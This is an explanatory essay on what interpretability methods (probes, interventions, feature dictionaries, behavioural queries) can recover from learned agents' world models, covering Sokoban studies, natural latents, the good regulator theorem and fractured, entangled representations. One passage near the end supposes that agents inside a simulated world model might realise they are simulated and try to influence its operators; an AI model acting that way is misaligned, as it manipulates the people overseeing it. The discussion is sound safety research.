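# What interpretability methods can recover from the knowledge stored in learned agents

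## Knowledge inside a learned agent, and the tools for reading it

A learned agent is a computer system that chooses its actions by a rule produced by training rather than written by a programmer. Examples include game-playing programs, robot controllers, and language models that carry out tasks on a computer. Nearly all learned agents are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are called weights, and training changes them until the agent does well. An agent that ignores its surroundings does badly at most tasks, so the weights come to hold a good deal of information about the agent's world. Nobody chooses where in the network this information is stored or what form it takes. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover this information.

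One practical reason to read an agent's knowledge is that a plan that achieves its goal can also have effects nobody asked for. If the agent's knowledge covers those effects, someone who can read it could find them before the agent acts. How far this is possible depends on what kinds of knowledge the agent has, how the network arranges it, and what each interpretability method can recover.

### Policies, with and without a built-in predictor

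An agent's policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed (and its goal, if someone gives it one) into an action. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, using a reward, which is a number that scores each step. The objective is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). The policy network starts with random weights, so the agent acts more or less at random. The training algorithm then shifts the weights slightly to make actions that led to more reward more probable, and the agent plays again. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent trained this way for 250 million steps in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

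The sum of rewards does not measure how the network stores what it has learned. Training is unconstrained when it aims only at performance and uses no penalty or special architecture to force the knowledge into a readable form.

A model-based agent includes a trained predictor that estimates what will follow a candidate action in a given situation, so the agent can simulate a sequence of moves before making any of them. MuZero, a game-playing agent from Google DeepMind, searches through such predictions before every move. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes how Dreamer, another model-based agent, improves its policy by training on runs its predictor generates. A model-free agent has no built-in predictor and learns its policy directly, often along with an estimate of future reward. But "model-free" refers only to the agent's design, and training might still produce something that predicts,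 spread across the agent's weights.

### Sokoban, and four things to know about it

Much of the research on this question uses Sokoban, a puzzle game played on a grid. In the version that Bush and colleagues use, the grid is eight squares by eight, with walls, four boxes and four targets, and the agent has to get every box onto a target. The agent moves up, down, left or right. When it steps into a square that holds a box, it pushes the box one square in the same direction, provided that square is free. It cannot pull boxes, so it can never get a box out of a corner, because it would have to push from a square occupied by a wall. If the corner is not a target, the level can no longer be solved, though the agent may still have dozens of other moves to make. Deciding whether a Sokoban level has a solution is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve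 with a reasonable amount of memory.

An agent that plays Sokoban may hold four kinds of knowledge. The state is where the agent, walls, targets and boxes currently are. The dynamics, also called the transition function, is how the state changes when the agent acts. For example, if the agent steps right into a box with free floor behind it, both move one square to the right. A plan is a sequence of actions the agent may take later, such as pushing the left-hand box down twice and then right. The value of a state is a single number, the total reward the agent can expect from there on.

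An agent can have some of these without the others. A network might represent the position of every box but have nothing that predicts what a push will do. It might also give a low value to boards with a cornered box, because such boards ended badly in training, without representing that the box can no longer move. Value is also a poor guide to unrequested consequences, because damage that doesn't reduce the reward doesn't change the value.

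The four also differ in where one would look for them. The state changes from board to board, so the network has to compute it for each one, and it should show up in the activations, the numbers the network computes for a particular input. The rules of Sokoban never change, so they can be stored in the weights, which stay fixed after training, and need not appear as a readable number in the activations for any board.

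### What "world model" means

Researchers often call an agent's knowledge of its environment a world model, a term Zhu finds "surprisingly ambiguous". Some use it for a representation of the state and others for the dynamics. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, mean the dynamics and explicitly exclude a representation of the state alone. They write P<sub>ss′</sub>(a) for the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. They define a world model as any estimate of these probabilities with a known bound on its error. Sokoban is deterministic, so each probability is 0 or 1.

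Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define "world model" in terms of state only and leave the effects of actions to future work. They had seen heated arguments in which it was unclear what people were disagreeing about. Such an argument could arise if one team read the position of every box from a network's activations and reported a world model, while another found nothing in the same network that predicts the effects of pushes and reported that there was none. Each team would be right about what it looked for. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, require both kinds of knowledge. In their account, a faithful model must preserve the full state in its internal code, and moving that code forward with the learned dynamics must give the same result as letting the real environment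 change and then encoding the new state.

The definition that Li and colleagues give makes precise what it means to find the state inside a network. Let W be the world, here the set of possible Sokoban boards. An observation function α turns a board into the network's input. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into activations, and the rest, f₂, turns the activations into an output, here a move. Now choose something simpler than the whole board that one would like to find, say the list of squares with boxes on them. Call the space of such lists M, and let φ be the function that takes a board to its list. The activations contain the world model M if there is a function g from activations to lists such that, for every board w,

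φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

Reading the list from the network after it processes the board must give the same answer as looking at the board directly. Real networks are never exact, so a good approximation is enough. The researcher must also choose φ and g from a class of simple functions fixed in advance, such as linear ones. Otherwise the definition would be empty, because a complicated enough g could compute the answer by itself. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner, where W is a living room and M is a position on a floor plan.

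Li and colleagues add conditions to rule out trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could read M straight from the input. It is *emergent* only if no equally simple function could read M from the output. It is *causal* if M determines some aspect of what the network goes on to do. The Sokoban agent studied by Bush and colleagues receives the board as symbols, seven numbers per square, so the positions of the boxes are available before the network has computed anything. Those positions, if found in the activations, are a world model by this definition, but not a learned one. A representation of the square to which the agent will later push a box could count as learned, because the input does not give that square.

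### Probes

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations. The simplest kind is linear. Let h be the list of activations at one square of the board, and let the fact be "box on this square". The probe computes the score

w·h + b,

where w is a list of numbers as long as h, the dot means "multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up", and b is one further number. A score above zero means "box". To find w and b, the researcher runs the agent on many boards, records h at each square along with whether a box was there, and fits the numbers that best separate the two cases. The test is then on levels that played no part in the fitting.

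In a network with only three activations per square, fitting the probe might give w = (2, −1, 1) and b = −0.5. If the activations on one square are (0.9, 0.2, −0.4), the score is 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.7, so the probe outputs "box". If they are (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) on another, the score is 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.6, so it outputs "no box". The logistic formula converts these scores into probabilities of a box of about 67% and 35%.

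Bush and colleagues probed an agent with 32 activations per square in each layer. Their probes predicted whether the agent would next push a box off a given square up, down, left or right, or never push one off it. Each of these five outcomes has a score with its own w, so a probe has 160 numbers in all. The correct answers come from what happens in the rest of the game, so these probes read the agent's plan, whereas a probe for "box on this square" reads the current state.

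The choice of boards also matters. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) took its data from hard levels, which a greedy player cannot solve, and left out the first five steps of each game because the agent was still forming its plan. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe can find only what someone thought to look for and could label. A successful probe also does not prove that the agent uses the information.

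A linear probe cannot read some facts even when the activations contain everything needed to work them out. Suppose four activations record whether there is a wall above, below, left and right of a box, and the probe has to predict whether the box is in a corner. Walls above and left make a corner, and so do walls below and right. Walls above and below make a corridor, and so do walls left and right. The scores of the two corners add up to the sum of all four weights plus 2b, and so do the scores of the two corridors. So no choice of w and b can give both corners a score above zero and both corridors a score below zero.

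A nonlinear probe can, because it is itself a small neural network, with one or two layers between the activations and the answer. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use two, of 128 and 64 units. For the corner, one unit could respond to a wall above or below, another to a wall left or right, and the output could require both. But this probe computes which boxes are in corners from four facts about walls, so it would succeed equally well if the agent had never combined those facts. This is why the definition above allows only simple functions.

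### Interventions, dictionaries and queries

An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's activations or weights, made to see how its behaviour changes. A researcher can set some activations to zero (ablation) or replace them with activations from a run on a different input (patching). Bush and colleagues add a probe's vector w to the activations at a square. In the small example above, adding w = (2, −1, 1) to the activations of the empty square raises the score by 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, from −0.6 to 5.4. The probe's output is now "box" as a direct result of the addition, so the experiment tests whether the agent also begins to act as if a box were there. In their levels with a short and a long route, they add the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one, and observe which way the agent goes.

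Feature dictionaries start without any labels. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the activations as a weighted sum,

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ,

where each d is a fixed direction in the space of activations and each a is the amount of that direction present on this input. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many directions at once, so on any one square all but a few of the amounts are zero. The number of directions n can be far larger than the number of activations. The reason for wanting this is the superposition hypothesis: a network may pack in more features than it has activations, provided few of them occur together. Names come afterwards. A researcher looks through the boards on which direction 212, say, is strongly present, notices that each has a box against a wall, and labels it accordingly. The label is a guess that needs testing,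 and nothing guarantees that the dictionary has an entry for the concept one wants.

In a behavioural query, the researcher gives the agent a chosen situation or goal and infers what it knows from what it does, without examining or changing the inside of the network. Richens and colleagues use either-or goals, which an agent satisfies by achieving one of two incompatible things. For example, a researcher could tell a Sokoban agent that accepts instructions to get either the left box or the right box onto a target. If the agent is good at reaching its goals, its first moves show which of the two it is more likely to achieve, and the researcher can use many such choices to determine what it expects its actions to do. The method needs an agent that accepts goals, which the Sokoban agents above do not.

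These tools recover some of what an agent knows without explaining the computation that produces it. Reverse-engineering aims to explain that computation. Sharkey and colleagues divide it into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypotheses. They place feature dictionaries in the first step. A dictionary alone goes no further, because it lists directions in the activations without showing how the weights compute them. In Sokoban, a linear probe might show that the network plans to push a box to the right. Reverse-engineering would have to show which weights process information about the walls and the target, and how they produce that plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) attempts this for one such network.

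### Terms for how knowledge is arranged

A network is modular if one part can change or disappear while the others keep working. The test for this, called double dissociation, comes from neuroscience. Removing part A must harm function A but not function B, and removing part B must harm function B but not function A. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) apply this test to neural networks in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*.

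The parts of a modular network can be subspaces, each spanned by one or more directions in activation space, even when no single neuron is specialised. Suppose p is 1 when a square holds a box, q is 1 when it is a target, and one neuron computes p + q while another computes p − q. Deleting either neuron damages both facts. But the neurons' sum is 2p and their difference is 2q, so each fact has its own direction, and erasing the activations along one direction leaves the other fact intact.

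*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a network's knowledge can be disordered. Knowledge is fractured when a network stores one concept in several disconnected pieces. A Sokoban network might have one mechanism for boxes stuck in the top left corner and an unrelated one for the bottom right, so correcting one would not change the other. Knowledge is entangled when unrelated concepts cannot change separately. The paper's example is an image generator in which the neurons that change a person's hair colour also change the foliage in the background. The opposite of fractured is unified, and the opposite of entangled is factored. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) uses the same terms and adds that interpretability research mostly describes representations and seldom evaluates how good they are.

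The changed foliage is an example of spill-over, an unintended change elsewhere in a network's behaviour after someone edits one piece of its knowledge. A side effect, by contrast, is a consequence of the agent's actions in the world that was not part of its goal. If the goal concerns only the left box, and the agent shoves the right box into a corner to clear the way, the stuck box is a side effect. Researchers do not always distinguish the two, and Kumar and colleagues use "side effects" for what happens inside an entangled network.

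### Three views

Kumar and colleagues suspect that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to leave an agent's knowledge fractured and entangled, however well the agent behaves. This contrasts with the view that a capable agent keeps its knowledge of the world in a separate, orderly store of concepts that people would recognise. Richens and colleagues argue that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned the dynamics of its environment, and that researchers can recover those dynamics from its choices alone, whatever the network looks like inside.

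## The view that an agent's world model is a separate, orderly store

Thane Ruthenis, who works on the theory of agents, argued for this view in his January 2023 essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*. The essay is about artificial general intelligence, a future system able to plan across as many domains as a person can. Ruthenis expects such an agent's world model to be a single module that the rest of the agent reads through fixed channels and that contains concepts people will recognise.

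By "world model" he means both a repository of concepts and facts and a simulation engine. The repository covers the current state, such as how many people are in the room, and a great deal of general knowledge, such as what counts as a tree. The engine, which corresponds roughly to the dynamics, uses those facts to work out what would happen in an imagined situation.

### Why the concepts would share a format

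The argument begins in a slightly earlier essay by Ruthenis, *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*. Suppose a customer wants a sculpture from an artist who can make only a few different ones. The two can number the sculptures and the customer can order by sending "1", but "1" must always mean the same sculpture. If there are too many possible sculptures to number, the customer has to build each order out of parts, such as the number of figures, their height and their expression. Each part must keep its meaning from one order to the next. Anyone who worked out the rules for composing orders could then read all of them, including orders nobody had sent before.

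Ruthenis thinks the same pressure applies inside an agent. The agent's planner searches for sequences of actions that reach a goal. The agent also has learned habits, which he calls shards or heuristics, that are triggered by situations without any search. Both the planner and the habits use knowledge of the world. If the code for "ice on the road" changed from day to day, neither the planner nor a habit of braking early could use it. An advanced agent would also have to edit its world model as it learned, for instance by adding a concept or merging two, and he expects these edits to need a stable format too.

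A format can be stable without being shared. The braking habit needs the code for ice to stay the same, but the codes for ice and for pedestrians don't need to have anything in common. Ruthenis partly concedes this in the earlier essay, where he expects each habit to learn its own way of reading the world model. The argument for a shared format therefore depends mostly on the planner, because only the planner has to be able to read any concept. An agent that runs mostly on habits would have much less reason to keep its concepts in one format.

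A programmer who had spent five years reading the MySQL source code doubted that working systems need clean modules. The programmer cited a function of more than 1,500 lines that refers to hundreds of variables and runs in the inner loop of almost every query. Twenty years of optimisation had produced it, and the programmer expected training to act on a network in the same way, by connecting any neuron to any other that carries useful information. Another commenter replied that the function is a small part of the program, and that comments in the code divide it into five phases. So a system can be orderly at one scale and tangled at another, and the argument about formats doesn't settle at which scale a network's knowledge of the world would be orderly.

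### Why there would be only one store

An agent could keep many small world models, each in its own format and serving one task. Ruthenis allows that this would be fine for an agent whose tasks never affect each other. His example is an AI trained to play chess and to argue with people. It can learn two unconnected models if the activities are separate, but it has to connect them if a person can argue with it during a game. The person's chess strategy gives clues about how they think, a heated argument may distract them from the board, and losing may change how they respond to the next argument.

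Planning strengthens the case, because an agent could start an argument on purpose to win the game. To find such plans, the planner needs access to everything the agent knows, since nobody can tell in advance which facts a goal will involve. Longer plans also depend on more distant causes, and a plan for the next decade may depend on almost anything. Ruthenis also cites some evidence from neuroscience that the human brain pools information from its separate compartments in distinct events, which coincide with conscious awareness.

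By this reasoning, an agent's world model should be more unified when its tasks are more varied and connected. A Sokoban agent has one small task, so finding a disorganized world model in it would be only weak evidence against Ruthenis's view.

He admits that the language models of the time did not look the way his argument predicts. In one fact-editing experiment, researchers changed a language model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The model then wrote about the tower as if it stood in Rome, but did not mention the tower when writing about Rome. A model that kept all its facts about Rome in one place should have mentioned the tower there too.

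Ruthenis offers three explanations. The unified model may exist without anyone having found it, it may form only in more capable systems, or there may be no pressure towards it after all. He believes in a mixture of the first two. Both are compatible with the evidence available at the time, which makes the hypothesis hard to test on any particular network. The second can still be tested across networks, because it becomes less plausible each time a more capable model shows the same one-way edits.

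### Whether different minds would form the same concepts

An orderly store would be of little use to a human reader if its concepts were alien. On this point, Ruthenis relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, a conjecture by John Wentworth, another researcher on the theory of agents. An abstraction here is a short summary that keeps the information needed for prediction. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which argues against the hypothesis, summarises it as the claim that some abstractions are "natural" in that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on them.

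Wentworth's standard example, which he repeats in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds, so an observer's detailed knowledge of the molecules soon becomes useless. After that, the best available predictions depend only on the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. This is true for a person, an alien or a superintelligence, because the chaos doesn't depend on the observer.

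Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about when one agent's concept is sure to have a translation into another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between them with a hidden quantity, Λ, but their hidden quantities may differ. Both have to satisfy a condition called mediation:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

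Once you know Λ, in other words, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. A second condition, redundancy, requires that either observable alone be enough to work out the hidden quantity:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A quantity that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas comes close. It can be measured from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the details of one chunk provide almost no information about those of a distant one.

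The theorem is that Alice can be certain of computing her quantity from Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is a natural latent. If it is, X₁ and X₂ each determine it, so it is something they have in common. Bob's quantity must contain everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so it determines Alice's too. For the other direction, Bob can use X₁ itself as his hidden quantity, since X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once he knows X₁. Alice must be able to compute her quantity from that choice too, so X₁ alone must determine it. The same argument applies to X₂, so her quantity meets the redundancy condition.

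The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. In the paper's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats the process. Someone who sees the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for a single fair flip. The theorem implies that someone who knows only the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's majority.

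But natural latents do not always exist. Suppose two switches are each on half the time and agree 75% of the time. The state of one does not determine the state of the other, so only a constant satisfies redundancy, and a constant cannot explain why the switches tend to agree. Alice could treat the first switch as the cause and Bob the second, and neither could recover the other's quantity exactly. The theorem also assumes that the two agents agree on their predictions and on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂.

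In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth writes that the theory of natural latents covers what information a system must pass on but "says a lot less about how to represent it". He calls the question of how neural networks represent the structure of their surroundings "much more wide open". Natural latents therefore support Ruthenis's claim that different minds would share concepts, but give little support to his claim that they would encode those concepts in the same way.

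Ruthenis himself raises a second problem, that one world may contain too many good abstractions. You can sort people by country, profession or political movement, and each sorting gives useful concepts, but you cannot recover the concept of a mathematician from concepts about nationalities. He is not troubled by this, because all of these groupings reflect real patterns.

A commenter on the essay said that an agent's world model might contain several rough matches for one human concept and might leave out other ways of dividing the world, depending on its training. Ruthenis agreed that an agent would learn only the groupings it had a use for. For example, a warehouse robot that sorts objects by weight and grip could have excellent natural abstractions of every object in the building but no concept of who owns them. Someone searching its world model for damage to other people's property would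 have to supply the ownership records separately.

### What an optimal agent keeps and what it drops

Ruthenis supports the claim that agents need a world model at all by citing a theorem from Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." (A regulator is anything that controls a system, such as a thermostat.) Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) explains that they proved much less than the title claims. They showed that the best regulator, if it has no needless randomness, behaves as though it first worked out the system's state and then chose its action from that. This leaves open how the regulator arrives at its action internally. In the original proof the regulator receives the state as its input, so a device that copies its input to its output could qualify as a "model". *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*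 agrees that neither the original theorem nor its simpler variants show anything about an agent's structure.

Wentworth's repaired version, known as the Gooder Regulator theorem, forces the issue by making the regulator remember. Information arrives in two rounds. The regulator first sees data X, keeps a summary M, and loses the rest. Later it sees further data Y and has to act on M and Y alone. Call the state of the system S. If the regulator always acts optimally, if M is as small as optimal action allows, and if Y can pose a varied enough set of decisions, then M holds exactly

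P(S | X),

the probability of each possible state given the first round of data. Ruthenis applies this to a trained network by taking X as the training data, M as the weights and Y as whatever the agent observes when it has to act.

A numerical example illustrates the condition on Y. A driver looks at the morning sky and may write down one note about the chance of rain. Later, the driver has to make a choice, such as whether to take a longer but better-drained road, which is worth taking only if the chance of rain exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is always 50%, the driver only needs to record whether the chance is above or below half. If the threshold could be anything, the driver has to record the chance itself, because even chances as close as 62% and 64% call for different choices when the threshold is 63%. A minimal note must also not distinguish between two skies that imply the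 same chance of rain, since they always lead to the same choices.

Ruthenis's own example is also about driving. An AI trained to drive a car would learn to notice heavy clouds because they go with rain, which affects visibility and handling. Its training data might also contain plenty of information about the number and paths of aircraft overhead, but an optimal minimal summary discards it because none of it changes any driving decision. In the theorem's terms, no Y makes the best action depend on the aircraft.

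Omitting the aircraft is harmless, but the minimal summary can omit a side effect for the same reason. Suppose the car's training never penalised noise, and its fastest route at night runs past a hospital. Whether the car wakes the patients doesn't affect any decision it was trained to make, so the summary leaves that out too. Finding nothing about noise in the car's world model would therefore not be evidence that the route is quiet. The world model can still help to predict some other side effects. Water on the road affects the car's driving decisions because it causes skids, and the same knowledge would help to predict when the car will soak a pedestrian.

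Real networks are neither optimal nor minimal. Ordinary training doesn't force a network to discard information it doesn't need, so it may keep some information about the aircraft. The theorem also doesn't specify the encoding, as Wentworth's post acknowledges, so any reversible scrambling of P(S | X) would satisfy it. It gives a reason to expect a capable agent to contain knowledge of the world, but not to expect that knowledge to be in a separate module with recognisable parts.

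### What reading the store would achieve

Finding a consistent format would make a world model much easier to interpret. In *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, Ruthenis compares three collections of unfamiliar programs. If the programs are in a known language such as Python, you can read them. If someone made them by scrambling machine code at random until it worked, understanding one hardly helps with the next. If they are all in one unknown language, you can read every program once you have deciphered the language. He thinks a world model resembles the third collection, so researchers could decode it all at once instead of concept by concept. An agent's habits resemble the second, since nothing forces them to share an internal structure.

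He goes further and argues that reading and editing the world model would be enough for alignment, the task of making an AI system do what people intend, even if the agent's plans and values stayed opaque. People usually care about abstract things, such as someone's wellbeing, but it is much easier to train an agent on things that sensors can measure. With a readable world model, designers could find the agent's own concept of what they care about and train towards that. They could retrain the existing agent, or keep only its world model and train a new policy on top of it, which would avoid any bad goals the old policy had picked up. They might even write the planner by hand. He adds that a readable model would solve the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, called eliciting latent knowledge.

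One reader objected that two agents with the same concepts but different purposes would behave very differently. Ruthenis agreed, and his proposal depends on this point. An agent can know what a paperclip is without wanting paperclips, so designers can reuse its concepts while replacing its goals.

Other readers doubted that a world model would contain the right concepts. One was very optimistic about locating objects such as chairs in it, but very pessimistic about locating "human values". Another said that, for any concept, a natural abstraction of it must exist, the AI must learn it faithfully, and people must be able to understand it. This reader thought these conditions were likely to hold for trees and dogs. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* said that concepts such as love and humour may depend on having a human kind of mind.

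Ruthenis answered that complicated concepts, such as human psychology, can still be useful enough for any advanced agent to learn. But he did not expect "human values" to be a natural abstraction. He had more hope for indirect targets, such as "do what I mean" or corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction). Another commenter noted that even tiny language networks have an easily found signal for whether a text is happy or sad. That signal is very different from a concept of what is good for people, since a cheerful text can describe something terrible.

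It is also unclear how much knowing the format would help with safety. Someone could know exactly how an agent stores its facts, say as links in a graph, and still have no way to tell advising a person from manipulating them. Ruthenis could reply that the format is only a means of getting at the content. That reply works if the agent has a concept of manipulation that matches ours, which again depends on how natural that concept is.

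Finding a plan's side effects requires recovering less from the agent's world model than alignment does. To learn that a plan will break a vase, a reader needs the agent's concepts of vases and breaking, which are more like the concept of a chair than the concept of values, and the reader can decide whether the vase matters. But the reader also needs the agent's prediction, and Ruthenis is least confident about this part. He writes that most of his arguments apply to the repository of concepts and not to the simulation engine, where he expects habits to interfere in opaque ways. Still, he expects that seeing which concepts are active, and how strongly, would reveal something about what the agent is simulating.

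He also describes world models as "lazy", in the programmer's sense that they work out details only when needed. A person thinking about a market does not picture every trader, but can imagine a few if necessary. An agent might therefore know enough to predict the broken vase but never do so, because its task doesn't require the prediction. Reading its activations during planning would then not reveal the broken vase, and someone would have to run the agent's world model on the plan and query it about the vase.

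### Building a world model instead of finding one

In *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (September 2025), Ruthenis stops looking for a world model inside an existing agent and aims instead to build a powerful one that has no agent attached and is readable from the start. Such a model might predict a plan's side effects directly, but it would not reveal what any particular learned agent knows.

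Ruthenis proposes compression as the method. A description that never repeats itself has to state what several things share only once, in a higher-level concept, so the shortest description of a large and varied body of data should be a hierarchy of abstractions. To keep the description readable, he would measure its length in a language people already understand, such as Python. The compressor might still shorten the description by using a new language, but it would have to define that language in Python first, and the definition would count towards the total length. Defining it through a neural network would make the description much longer, because every weight would count. He expects the shortest definition to be a chain of small steps, each simple enough for a person to follow.

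His evidence that this is possible is that people understand an economy or a large program in pieces that fit into working memory, so the world must allow a description of that kind. One objection is that attempts to build AI out of explicit symbols have repeatedly failed. He replies that those attempts tried to learn by manipulating symbols, while his agenda requires only that the end product be symbolic and allows any process for finding it.

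The work divides into three problems. The first is to learn an abstraction from many examples of its parts, such as a cell from its molecules, and he considers the theory here well developed. The second, which he calls "truesight", is to recognise a familiar abstraction in new material. For example, a glider in Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, remains the same object as it moves across different squares. The third is to sort raw data into sets of comparable examples, and he had only preliminary ideas for how to do this. The problems are also circular, because learning abstractions requires recognising them, which requires having already learned some. He nonetheless gave an optimistic estimate of three to five years, and offered between $5 and $100 to anyone who found a flaw that changed his mind.

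One reader argued that a good world model needs an agent to build it, because there are infinitely many things to find out and only a goal makes some of them worth the effort. For example, someone interested enough in wrinkled shirts could discover more about them than any human has known. Ruthenis replied that people could choose the data to suit their purpose, and that the operator could supply the goal.

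A researcher in program induction, the automatic inference of programs from data, thought the agenda would need a revolution in that field. Ruthenis answered that before the car, travelling at 120 km/h would have seemed to require a revolution in horse-breeding. The researcher replied that program induction already uses neural networks and has worked with hierarchical concepts for years, and asked what the new approach would add. Ruthenis responded by private message, so the public exchange does not include an answer.

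A model that predicts the world well has to predict the agents in it, and another critic worried that some of those agents might realise they are in a simulation and try to influence whoever is running it. Ruthenis treats this as one of the main ways the project could fail. His simplest remedy is to leave agents out of the data, which might be acceptable for a model of biology or physics. But it would seriously restrict a model of side effects, since many of the consequences people care about happen to people or depend on how they react.

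The last objection was based on Shane Legg's 2006 theorem that powerful predictors must be complex, which led a reader to doubt that any model could be both powerful and interpretable. Ruthenis replied that Wikipedia is far too complex for anyone to hold in mind but is still easy to use, because readers look up only the part they need. Legg's theorem does concern total complexity and doesn't determine how a predictor is organised. But an encyclopedia is easy to use because its articles mostly make sense on their own, and the agenda has yet to show that an accurate model of the world would divide up as conveniently.

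## The view that training leaves knowledge fractured and entangled

Ruthenis expects the demands of planning to push a capable agent's knowledge into order, but Kumar and colleagues doubt that success at a task creates any such pressure. They hypothesise that training a network to meet a specific objective tends to leave its knowledge fractured, with one concept split into several pieces, and entangled, with unrelated concepts tied together. They compare such knowledge to spaghetti code, in which slightly different copies of the same logic sit in many files. They use the term "representational optimism" for the opposite belief, that good internal organisation develops by itself as models grow.

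As a toy example, suppose a network has to draw a face with two eyes, each of size 1. If a single weight s sets the size of both, the squared error is 2(s − 1)². If each eye has its own weight, the error is (s₁ − 1)² + (s₂ − 1)². Gradient descent can reduce either error to zero, and both networks then draw the same face. But in the second network nothing connects s₁ to s₂, so anyone who wants bigger eyes has to find and change both. The error depends only on the drawing, so it does not favor the shared weight.

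### One skull, two networks

To look for this difference in real networks, Kumar and colleagues needed two networks with the same behaviour but different histories. They found the first on Picbreeder, a website where visitors selectively bred pictures.

Each Picbreeder picture came from its own small network. The network takes a pixel's horizontal coordinate x, vertical coordinate y and distance d from the centre, and outputs that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, which therefore shows everything the network does. Recording any neuron's activation at every pixel likewise gives a picture of that neuron's behaviour on all inputs. Nobody could produce such a picture for a neuron in a language model.

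A visitor saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents. The site then made the next 15 by randomly altering the parents' networks, sometimes changing a weight and sometimes adding a neuron or a connection. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from. The site set no target. People followed whatever looked interesting, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

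Kumar and colleagues trained the second network to copy that skull. The evolved network was an irregular web of connections, so they first rewrote it as an equivalent network with ordinary layers. They kept this layout, replaced the weights with random ones, and ran gradient descent for 100,000 steps to match the colours of all 256 × 256 pixels. The copy looks the same as the original. Because both networks have the same layout, an orderly solution certainly existed among the possible weights, but gradient descent did not find it.

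The neuron pictures from the evolved network are mostly symmetric from the early layers on. They show only 24 distinct patterns, and the other neurons repeat patterns from earlier layers. Different neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the final output. The 12 layers before it contain a patchwork of fine-grained patterns, many of which look nothing like a skull.

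Early symmetry lets a network reuse what it has learned. A neuron that computes a bell curve of x has the same value at x and −x, so everything computed from that neuron alone is symmetric too. The evolved network can therefore produce both eye sockets by specifying one, while the trained network builds the two sides separately even though they match.

Kumar and colleagues then ran weight sweeps, gradually varying one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth and another makes it wink. In the trained network, the sweeps smear and distort the skull, nearly always breaking its symmetry. They repeated the comparison with a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network only swings the stem around the top of the apple. In the trained apple network, one weight changes both the apple's size and the stem, and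 another changes the colour of both the stem and the background. The published examples show each network at its best, but Kumar and colleagues also released the full set of sweeps.

### Whether the order could be hidden

The trained network might have an order that pictures of single neurons don't show. In the earlier example of neurons that compute p + q and p − q, each neuron mixes two facts, although each fact has its own direction. Kumar and colleagues tested for such hidden order. They redrew the activations along their principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, and the trained skull network looked only slightly tidier. They also swept groups of weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on treating neurons as the units. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained one still fell apart. Networks with ReLU neurons,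 a more standard type, showed the same disorder.

These checks provide stronger evidence about symmetry than about separate parts. Each neuron in a layer is a weighted sum of any full set of directions in that layer, so if those directions all had symmetric pictures, every neuron would be symmetric too. The trained network's neurons are not symmetric, so no change of directions can make the whole layer symmetric. Random sweeps can, however, miss directions that control separate parts. If one direction controlled the apple's stem and another its body, a random direction would mix the two, and sweeping it would change both. Researchers who want to rule out separate directions therefore have to search for them.

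### What follows for interpretability

Any test that only observes outputs gives the same results for the two skull networks, so an agent's performance doesn't tell us how its knowledge is arranged or how hard it will be to read. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) makes the same argument from theory rather than experiments. Two internal mechanisms can match on everything measurable from outside and still respond differently when edited. Training for accurate predictions alone therefore gives little reason to expect parts that can be edited one at a time.

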